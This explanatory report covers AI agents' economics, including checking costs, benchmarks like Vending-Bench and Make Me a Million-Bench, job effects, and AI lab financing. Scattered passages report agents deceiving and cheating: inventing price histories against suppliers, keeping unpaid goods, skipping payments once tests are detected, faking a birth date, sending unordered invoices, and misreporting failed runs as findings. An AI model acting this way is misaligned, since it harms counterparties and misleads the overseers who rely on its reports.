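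At a 15.8% success rate, attempting a $600 project is worthwhile only if the attempt and the check together cost less than $95. The Center for AI Safety let Fable spend up to $150 on each project. Opus could spend up to $50, which is its break-even point, so an attempt that used the full budget would leave nothing for a check. Average spending was below these caps, and a client who knows which kinds of project a model does well can avoid most of the failures. The models were probably still a bad deal as a replacement for freelancers across the whole range of projects.

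The Center for AI Safety also couldn't cut the cost of checking by automating it. It calibrated an AI judge on earlier models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and untextured. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are still weak at operating such software. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare them, but clients can't rely on it to decide which work to accept.

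METR's time horizons can be used in the break-even rule because each comes with a success rate. At a model's 50% horizon, AI is cheaper if an attempt and its check cost less than half of what a person would charge. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes. At $75 an hour, a person would charge $400 for a task of that length, so the attempt and the check must together cost less than $200. But horizons measured on software tasks don't carry over to freelance work in general. On the Remote Labor Index, models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. Models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

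Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In February, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his job over to models, which failed every task (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*). By October, the best models met 65% of the marking criteria in a larger test by Hong and colleagues. In November, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard for employees.

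Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% on those criteria does not mean a 65% success rate. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer who checked only the formatting and arithmetic would have missed this mistake. There is a similar gap between partial credit and finished work on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, where Gemini 4 Carbon had an average score of 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks.

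Unfinished AI work can still save money if it is quick to repair. In the two-hour example, a $10 attempt that always needs correcting saves money if checking and fixing it take less than 112 minutes. AI can also become the cheaper option for a task quite suddenly. Hong's team dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

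### Why task scores don't add up to a job

Test designers choose tasks that they can describe in writing and supply with all the necessary files. In an actual job, someone first has to find out what the client wants, and may have to persuade a colleague, chase missing information or take the blame for a mistake. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the model nearly as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A law firm could therefore still need a lawyer even if a model passed every test of a lawyer's written work.

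Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of an agent that could do the task but fails because it can't pass a website's check that users are human. A company that wanted the work done would give the agent access. Companies can also reorganise the work around what agents do well, as when Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a group of Claude agents to write a compiler that can compile the Linux kernel. Published scores also go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index results are from July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long.

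Choosing typical work can also mislead. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy, even though AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. A model that halves the cost of chip design but is useless to estate agents may matter more than one that helps slightly in both fields.

Partial replacement is hard to see in job counts, because a contractor who loses a tenth of their orders to AI is still employed. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor (Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*).

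### Is there work for hundreds of millions of agents?

If AI work passes the break-even test widely enough, the number of chips will determine how much of it customers can get. In October 2026, Li and Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, counting each continuously running session of a top model as one agent. They multiplied their forecast of chip production by the number of agents each chip can serve. Construction delays could keep some of those chips idle for a while.

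Each agent works around the clock, or 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40. Together, the agents work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, while the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These comparisons include only hours worked, not speed or quality. Agents can work much faster than people, though not always as well.

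Li and Bye's main uncertainty is whether demand will grow fast enough to justify the investment or companies will end up with a glut of agents. If only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. If the low revenue estimate is matched with the low estimate of agents, and the high with the high, an agent costs very roughly $18 to $45 per hour. Many office workers cost about that much, so at today's prices a frontier agent has to get more done in an hour than a person does to be cheaper. Prices will surely fall, which would increase demand for agents but reduce revenue per chip.

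Somebody also has to check this work. If people spent ten minutes reviewing every two hours of an agent's running time, 33 million agents would need about 12 million full-time reviewers, and 171 million agents would need about 60 million. Companies seem unlikely to find that many qualified reviewers by 2027. Much of the capacity will therefore have to go to work that a computer or other agents can check, or to work where mistakes do little harm.

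### Automating nine tasks out of ten

Economists call two tasks substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is more useful when there is more of the other. Drafting and negotiating a contract are complements, because extra drafts don't help a client who can't reach an agreement. When tasks are complements and AI does only some of them, the remaining human work limits output.

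A contract might take a lawyer ten hours, spread over ten tasks. If AI takes over nine of those tasks, output per lawyer depends on how long the nine used to take and how much checking they still need.

| Working time automated | Checking per automated hour | Lawyer's hours per contract | Output per lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 1 | 10 times |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 2.5 | 4 times |
| 60% | None | 4 | 2.5 times |
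| 60% | 10 minutes | 5 | 2 times |

The gain is tenfold only if the nine tasks took up nine-tenths of the time, nobody checks the results and the lawyer can spend every freed hour on the remaining task. If only senior partners can negotiate and they have no spare time, the firm completes no more contracts than before, however fast it drafts them.

However, the partners' time becomes more valuable. If a client pays $1,000 for a contract and drafting costs $600, the firm can pay up to $400 for the negotiation. If AI cuts the cost of drafting to $50, the firm can pay up to $950. Competition between firms would pass some of this gain to clients, but the junior lawyers who did the drafting would get none of it unless they learned to negotiate.

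Similar limits apply to research and to the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most economic work needs. Narrow capabilities could improve very quickly without much effect on the rest of the economy.

Whether automation reduces employment also depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose output per lawyer rises fourfold and the price of a contract falls to a quarter. If the price elasticity of demand is −1, clients buy four times as many contracts and the firm needs as many lawyers as before. If it is −0.5, they buy only twice as many, and half the lawyers lose their jobs.

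### What has happened to jobs so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But hiring had stalled, and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). A change that small is well within the survey's margin of error, and the figure can't show whether AI contributed.

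Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). American employers normally lay off well over a million people a month, so this is less than half a percent of the total. Goldman does see AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the previous trend, so this work may so far have created more jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI.

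The layoff count could be wrong in either direction. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI made them unnecessary. Another company may stop replacing people who leave, which produces no layoffs but makes it harder for graduates to find a first job. The stall in hiring is consistent with the second case, but high interest rates or weak demand could cause it just as well.

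*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but around nine in ten executives saw no effect on their firms' employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The paper came out in February 2026, so it provides little evidence about the coding agents whose sales took off around then.

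### Late effects or small ones

There are good reasons to expect a delay. Hong's team suggests that AI has had little economic effect because work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the faults. When models get good enough at a task, companies can hand it over completely, and many tasks could reach that point within a short time. Companies also have to change how they work. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, some four decades after the first power stations. Many had put electric motors into buildings laid out for steam engines, and the large gains came when owners redesigned the factories.

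*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024) makes the best-known argument for small effects. It multiplies the share of economic activity that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. People who find that figure too low have some reason for caution, because complementary tasks and expensive checking can hold down the savings even when models improve.

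Acemoglu's method is sound for modest changes, but his inputs came from studies of much weaker models. If AI could profitably take over 20% of activity and halve its cost, the same multiplication would give 10%. The share of freelance projects that AI completes to a professional standard rose sixfold in under eight months, so a forecast based on the models of 2023 is probably far too low. But a better model's work is not necessarily cheaper to check. Agents spread first in programming partly because it has automatic tests. Large effects on employment are most likely to appear next in other work that a company can test cheaply. A client who needs an hour to judge a bathroom design will save much less, even if the design costs almost nothing.

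## Can an AI agent earn enough to pay for its own computing?

Suppose an AI agent rents a model by the token, sells its work and spends any profit on more computing. Customers will hire it only if buying and checking its work costs them less than a person's work would. Let *w* be the agent's hourly earnings after advertising, materials, payment fees and refunds but before computing costs, and let *c* be its hourly computing cost. The agent can pay for its own computing when *w* > *c*.

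If it puts all its money into computing, each dollar buys 1/*c* hours of work, which bring in *w*/*c* dollars. Starting with *M*₀, after *n* rounds it has

$$M_n = M_0\left(\frac{w}{c}\right)^n$$

where a round runs from paying for the tokens to receiving the customers' money. The growth rate per round is (*w* − *c*)/*c*.

In the tests that O'Shei describes, Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per 45-minute task, or $35.39 an hour, which gives an idea of *c*. The table shows what would happen to an agent that had this hourly cost and started with $1,000.

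| Net earnings per hour | Return on each dollar of computing | Money after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $0.85 | $192 |
| $38 | $1.07 | $2,040 |
| $50 | $1.41 | $31,700 |

At $50 an hour, the money doubles about every two rounds. That takes two weeks if customers pay weekly and two months if they pay monthly. The formula assumes the agent can sell every extra hour at the same price. After ten rounds at $50 an hour, it would need customers for about 900 hours of work per round.

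Working faster doesn't by itself help an agent pay for its computing. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. An agent using it could do more work per hour, but *w*/*c* would halve unless customers paid extra for speed.

### Simulated businesses

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. The agent looked up wholesalers, ordered by email, set prices and had a second program stock the machine. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies. It also made up each product's normal price and sales, and how strongly customers would react to a price change.

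Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, and o3-mini with $907. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. Four of the nine models lost money on average, and even the best ones had runs that failed. In one, Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When it was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI. These failures didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a larger memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

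Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder because it lasts a full simulated year, in which suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries come late and customers demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. The top models keep working steadily through the year and find good prices, whereas the models of early 2025 did less and less after about 120 days. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

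Astra's gain comes to $1.71 for each hour of the simulated year. An agent that ran without a break at $35.39 an hour would spend a year's profit in 18 days. A vending machine can therefore pay for an agent only if the agent is idle most of the time. A run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $2,400 to $4,000 at Fable 5.2's prices, plus input charges. The agent also has little to reinvest in, because thinking harder doesn't bring one machine more customers.

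*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger business to run for 180 simulated days, with 20 machines and a shared warehouse. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that restocked by fixed rules. Such a program costs almost nothing to run, so to get this job an agent has to beat cheap software as well as people. The models also ranked differently by profit per dollar of inference than by profit alone.

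SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI researchers published in the same month as Vending-Bench, tests models on 1,488 real freelance jobs, worth $1 million in total, that the software company Expensify had posted on Upwork. In about half, the model writes code that must pass tests checked by professional engineers. In the others, it chooses between freelancers' proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, notionally earning about $400,000, and completed 26% of the coding tasks in a public subset. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed 80%, although OpenAI had revised the set by then.

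The coding tasks paid about $540 on average. Even at a 26% success rate, an attempt would be worth about $140, five times the average cost of running Fable 5.2 on a benchmark task. But nobody paid the models. Expensify had already described each job, set a price and paid a person to do it, so the models never had to find a client or win the work.

### Why simulated profit may not carry over

An agent's earnings in a simulation depend on what the simulation's designers assumed about customers. Shi and colleagues took more care over this than most by building their simulator from the sales records of 99 real machines. It matched total sales in later weeks to within 0.7%. But they chose the customers' sensitivity to price themselves and didn't check it against real behaviour, so an agent that sets clever prices in the simulator may only be exploiting that assumption.

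Models also detect that they are in a test. Fable 5.2 had knowledge of the Vending-Bench paper, including how the benchmark calculates demand, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed orders too small for wholesale discounts, haggled weakly and came twelfth, so its score may understate what it could do in a real shop. Suspicion can also raise a score. At a conference run by AI Engineer, Andon Labs showed Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

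Some simulated income comes from conduct that would lead a real supplier to stop delivering or sue. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus inventing price histories to use against suppliers and GPT-6 Sol keeping goods it had not paid for.

### Real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and Claude also had what The Decoder's article *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* calls an identity crisis.

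In the second phase, Anthropic used stronger models, gave the agent software for tracking customers and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The improvement came from both better tools and better models, and the customers were still mostly Anthropic's own staff. People could still manipulate such agents. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a similar machine to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

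Larger shops have done badly so far. A San Francisco store run by one of Andon Labs' agents was losing money fast in September 2026 and had no customers when a journalist visited, according to the same Slashdot item. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model.

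Online businesses avoid rent and stock, but they have to find customers. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. The agent gained five users, earned no revenue and lost $447. About $100 of the loss came out of its starting balance, and the rest was presumably its token bill, which works out to roughly $14.50 an hour.

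Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 each, a computer and up to 72 hours to run a business (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). The models sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and made no sales except for $5 that Grok paid itself. They spent about $360 on their businesses and $2,800 on inference. Inference averaged only about $5.60 per agent-hour, partly because most of the agents chose to sleep for most of the time.

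The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, went somewhat better. Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra's successor GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. They had bank accounts, card payments, web hosting and email, but the rules forbade unsolicited messages. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the revenue:

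| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Fable's best sellers were same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for building permits. All the sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Judging from its revenue and losses, Fable spent about $1,710. If 4% had bought something, at the same average price, revenue would have been about $1,640, close to break-even.

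But these losses leave out computing, for which Andon Labs published no figure. At $5.60 an hour, 77 hours of computing would cost about $430 per business, which would triple Fable's average loss. At $35.39 an hour, it would cost $2,700. However, three days is a short time to build a business, and advertising that loses money at first can pay off later if customers return. The agents also made real sales, which is progress compared with the earlier trials, though they had more money to spend on advertising.

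### Rivals with the same model

An agent that does find a profitable trade will soon face competitors, because anyone can rent the same model and enter the market almost at once. Suppose a job costs $26.54 in tokens and a person would charge $150. One agent offers to do it for $140, a rival offers $130, and the price keeps falling until it is close to $26.54. Each agent then earns little more than its computing costs, so growth stops and customers keep the savings.

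Cheaper tokens raise an agent's profit only briefly. According to Franzen, Fable 5.2's tokens cost 20% less than its predecessor's. An agent that had been breaking even would at first earn $1.25 for each dollar of computing, but so would its rivals, and they would soon cut their prices. If the client fixes the price instead, agents can waste the profit by competing for the job. If twenty agents each spend $26.54 on the same $540 task, they spend $530.80 in total, and only one gets paid.

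In a version of Andon Labs' simulation where several agents sell at the same location, each model made less than it did alone. GPT-6 Sol's earnings fell from $14,428 to $10,530, Grok 4.7's from $10,537 to $7,930, and Opus 5.5's from $9,235 to $8,094. Identical models might well compete harder than these three different ones. In an earlier game, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to keep prices up by proposing a minimum price but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

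An agent could keep its profit if it had something its rivals couldn't rent, such as a good reputation, private data or an exclusive contract. Even then, if many agents earned well while chips were scarce, they would bid up the price of computing and lose part of their profit to the chips' owners.

### The person or firm behind the agent

Under current law an AI system can't own money or be a party to a contract, so a person or firm has to do both. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the website of a business that an AI agent runs with $100 and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. A person had to open its accounts. On its second day the business had sold nothing, and the agent had found another AI-run business that sold similar products and reported no revenue after about 200 days.

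Andon Labs' agents met the same obstacle even though they had accounts. Faisal reports that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Neon twice entered a made-up date of birth on a form, which Fable refused to do. An agent will often have to wait for a person if it follows these rules, and may lose the account or create a legal problem for its owner if it ignores them.

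The owner is also responsible for what the agent does. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work that nobody had ordered, and the firm had to stop them and cancel the bills. If an agent runs 24 hours a day, paying someone $75 to supervise it for one of those hours adds $3.13 to its hourly cost, which is more than Astra's simulated vending machine earned per hour. The profit belongs to the owner, so the agent can reinvest it only if the owner agrees.

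### Ability and tendency

Backlund and Petersson present Vending-Bench partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that agents with very different goals would seek the same resources. When the resource is money from honest work, one premise of their argument is that the agent can earn it. Whether a model would try to earn money without being told to is a separate question.

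We can learn little about that tendency from these experiments, because the operators told the agents to make money. Bottleneck Labs' prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Even so, one of its agents slept for more than 40 hours in a row. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data.

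An agent that wanted money for its own purposes would also stop trading if it expected to lose money, so stopping doesn't prove that models have no interest in resources. A better test would give agents an unrelated task and an honest way to earn money, without telling them to use it. Researchers could then vary how useful money would be for the task and see whether agents earned more when it would help.

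## Who pays while revenue falls short of the compute bill?

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute over the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, so compute alone cost it more than its customers paid. Anthropic's revenue had already overtaken its compute bill, but it has promised to buy far more compute than it uses now.

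| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Compute spending per quarter | About $12.5 billion (2026 average) | Nearly $10 billion (third quarter) |
| Growth in compute spending | 3-fold a year | 4-fold a year |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9–13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Latest large funding | $122 billion, March 2026 | $117.6 billion, November 2026 |
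| Future compute commitments | $750 billion | $895 billion |

The growth rates come from Epoch AI, which puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023. The lower figure for OpenAI's loss is from Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, and means that OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar of revenue. It is probably an adjusted loss, which usually leaves out share-based pay. The higher figure is from the Financial Times, quoted by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

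The commitments are harder to compare because they cover different periods. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run through 2030, or almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its run-rate revenue. Anthropic's total is larger but extends over about two decades, according to Rijo. That averages $45 billion a year, only a little more than Anthropic was already spending. The early years will probably cost more than the average, because chip leases tend to last about five years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports $150–175 billion of expected compute payments that the total excludes. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of the $630 billion in its main infrastructure contracts, even if it did not use the capacity.

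### Selling shares in future models

Customers pay for what a laboratory's models can do today, while investors who buy its shares pay for profits it may earn from models nobody has trained yet. The laboratory can therefore raise money for chips based on the capability it expects to have, and the investors bear much of the loss if that capability never arrives or doesn't sell.

PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50% to justify the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May 2026. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November and was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If expected revenue rose in proportion to the company's value, investors were counting on about $630–820 billion in 2030, eight to ten times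 Anthropic's run rate at the end of October.

A high valuation also lets the existing owners give up less of the company for the same money. In November, Anthropic received $117.6 billion for new shares that made up about 8% of the company, with $91.6 billion coming from the public offering and $26.0 billion from business partners (Anthropic, 2026). In February, investors had put in $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion including the new money, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On those terms, raising $117.6 billion would have meant selling about 25% of the company. At Epoch's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, $117.6 billion would build and equip about 2.7 gigawatts of data centres. If Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, the same money would cover the whole compute bill for about 14 months.

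OpenAI raised its $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Radar Digital reports that it has since cut the target for its next fundraising to $20 billion, and Parekh doesn't expect it to go public until 2027. Investors can lower their expectations within weeks, but a laboratory may take years to get out of its compute contracts.

### The hyperscalers' own cash

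Laboratories rent much of their compute, so others must first pay for the data centres. Until recently, the hyperscalers paid mostly with cash from their other businesses. Their capital expenditure was $416 billion in 2025 and is on course for $777 billion in 2026, with about $1.1 trillion forecast for 2027, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared this spending with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Capital expenditure was growing by 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. Epoch expected capital expenditure to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though the date moves by a quarter or so depending on where the trend begins. At those growth rates, capital expenditure equals 72% of cash flow a year before that point and 138%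 a year after. Oracle's capital expenditure had already exceeded its cash flow, Amazon's was about to, and Microsoft's was not projected to until 2028.

Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 30% in a year, but its free cash flow, which is what remains after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion (The Next Web, 2026). Amazon and the others still report large profits because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its life. A company that buys $100 billion of chips with a five-year life pays $100 billion at once but deducts only $20 billion a year from its profits.

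The hyperscalers have therefore also turned to outside investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, The Decoder reports. Amazon must repay its bonds whether or not its AI data centres make money. The hyperscalers have also signed large leases, according to FactSet (2026). A lease requires little cash at signing, so capital expenditure figures can leave out much of what a company has promised to pay.

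### How Anthropic borrowed against a lease

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Most of it is private credit, meaning that investment funds, insurers and other institutions lend directly on terms they negotiate. The largest part paid for Google's TPUs:

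1. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. A company set up for this one deal, AI XPV Platform, arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from lenders led by funds that Apollo manages, with Blackstone and several banks.
3. AI XPV buys the racks as they become ready and owns them. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.
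4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and must cover part of any shortfall.

Broadcom sells more chips if the deal goes ahead, and lenders know its finances much better than Anthropic's. It promises to absorb losses, but doesn't supply the $30 billion that it guarantees. The lenders are in three groups, called tranches:

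| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion. The A lenders would get the $15 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. Broadcom's liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion, so the A lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion.

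At the B rate, the A2 debt would cost another $660 million a year in interest. Epoch points out that this figure overstates the guarantee's value, because A2 lenders also get their money back first.

If Anthropic's rent repays all the debt over five years at an average interest rate of about 6%, the rent comes to $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly all the revenue Anthropic had when it announced the plan, but a tenth of its run rate in October 2026. The deal made sense only to lenders who expected Anthropic to grow very quickly, or who trusted Broadcom to pay if it didn't.

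The buildings have separate loans. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Construction could go ahead at all five sites at once because the work was split among several developers who already had power connections and permits. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, will rent the buildings and supply them to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In return for the guarantee at the Lake Mariner site, its developer, TeraWulf, gave Google rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Even with the guarantee, that site's $3.2 billion of debt carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because lenders worry about construction delays.

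Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. At Epoch's figure of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, that would cost at least $600 billion.

### A circular deal in numbers

Circular financing goes further than a guarantee because the supplier funds the purchase of its own goods. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in a laboratory worth $90 billion, and the laboratory might spend the full $10 billion on the maker's chips, which cost $2.5 billion to produce.

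| | Chip maker | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Pays $10 billion, gets $10 billion back and spends $2.5 billion on production, so it is down $2.5 billion | Receives $10 billion and spends $10 billion |
| Revenue from the deal | $10 billion, with $7.5 billion of gross profit | None until it sells something made with the chips |
| Ownership | Gains 10% of the laboratory | Gains the chips, while its earlier owners' share falls to 90% |
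| Main risk | The stake loses value | Customers don't buy enough to cover power, staff and the next chips |

The chip maker has in effect traded chips for a tenth of the laboratory. Its first-year accounts show the same sales and gross profit as a cash sale to an ordinary customer would, but it holds shares instead of $10 billion in cash.

If the laboratory's sales disappoint and its value falls from $100 billion to $20 billion, the stake is worth $2 billion. The maker writes off $8 billion, more than the $7.5 billion profit it reported earlier. The laboratory also stops ordering, so the maker loses a customer in the same year. The maker may then have to compete with its own chips if the laboratory resells them. If the laboratory's value instead triples, the stake is worth $30 billion and the maker does far better than it would have from a cash sale.

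The deal's cost to the chip maker depends on whether other customers would have bought the chips. If others would have paid cash for them, the maker gave up $10 billion of sales to get its stake. If nobody else wanted them, it gave up only the $2.5 billion production cost, and its reported revenue made demand look stronger than it was. Critics of circular deals worry mainly about the second case.

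### What became of the announced deals

Many of the best-known deals have an "up to" in them. The table separates the headline from what had actually happened.

| Deal | Headline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts | A letter of intent; in early 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round instead |
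| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI may buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | Depends on installing up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, the first planned for late 2026, and on AMD's share price |
| Oracle and OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI to buy about $300 billion of compute over five years | Payments mostly due from 2027 |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $15 billion for Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion with Microsoft | Paid "a portion" by February 2026 |
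| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $25 billion for Anthropic | $5 billion at once, the rest on milestones |
| Seven suppliers and Anthropic, November 2026 | $26 billion of shares | Paid |

In AMD's deal, unlike Nvidia's, the supplier gives its own shares to the customer. OpenAI would receive the last of them only if AMD's share price reached $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. OpenAI could sell shares to pay for AMD's chips, and AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost because each would own a smaller part of the company.

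OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue run rate. Oracle has to build the data centres before OpenAI pays for using them, which helps explain why Oracle's capital expenditure overtook its cash flow before anyone else's. In February 2026 Oracle announced plans to raise $45–50 billion that year from lenders and shareholders, and it will still owe its lenders if OpenAI can't pay.

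Even a fixed-price contract may guarantee less than its total value. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. But the deal has a ninety-day exit clause, so after the initial period SpaceX can be sure of only about $3.75 billion at any time.

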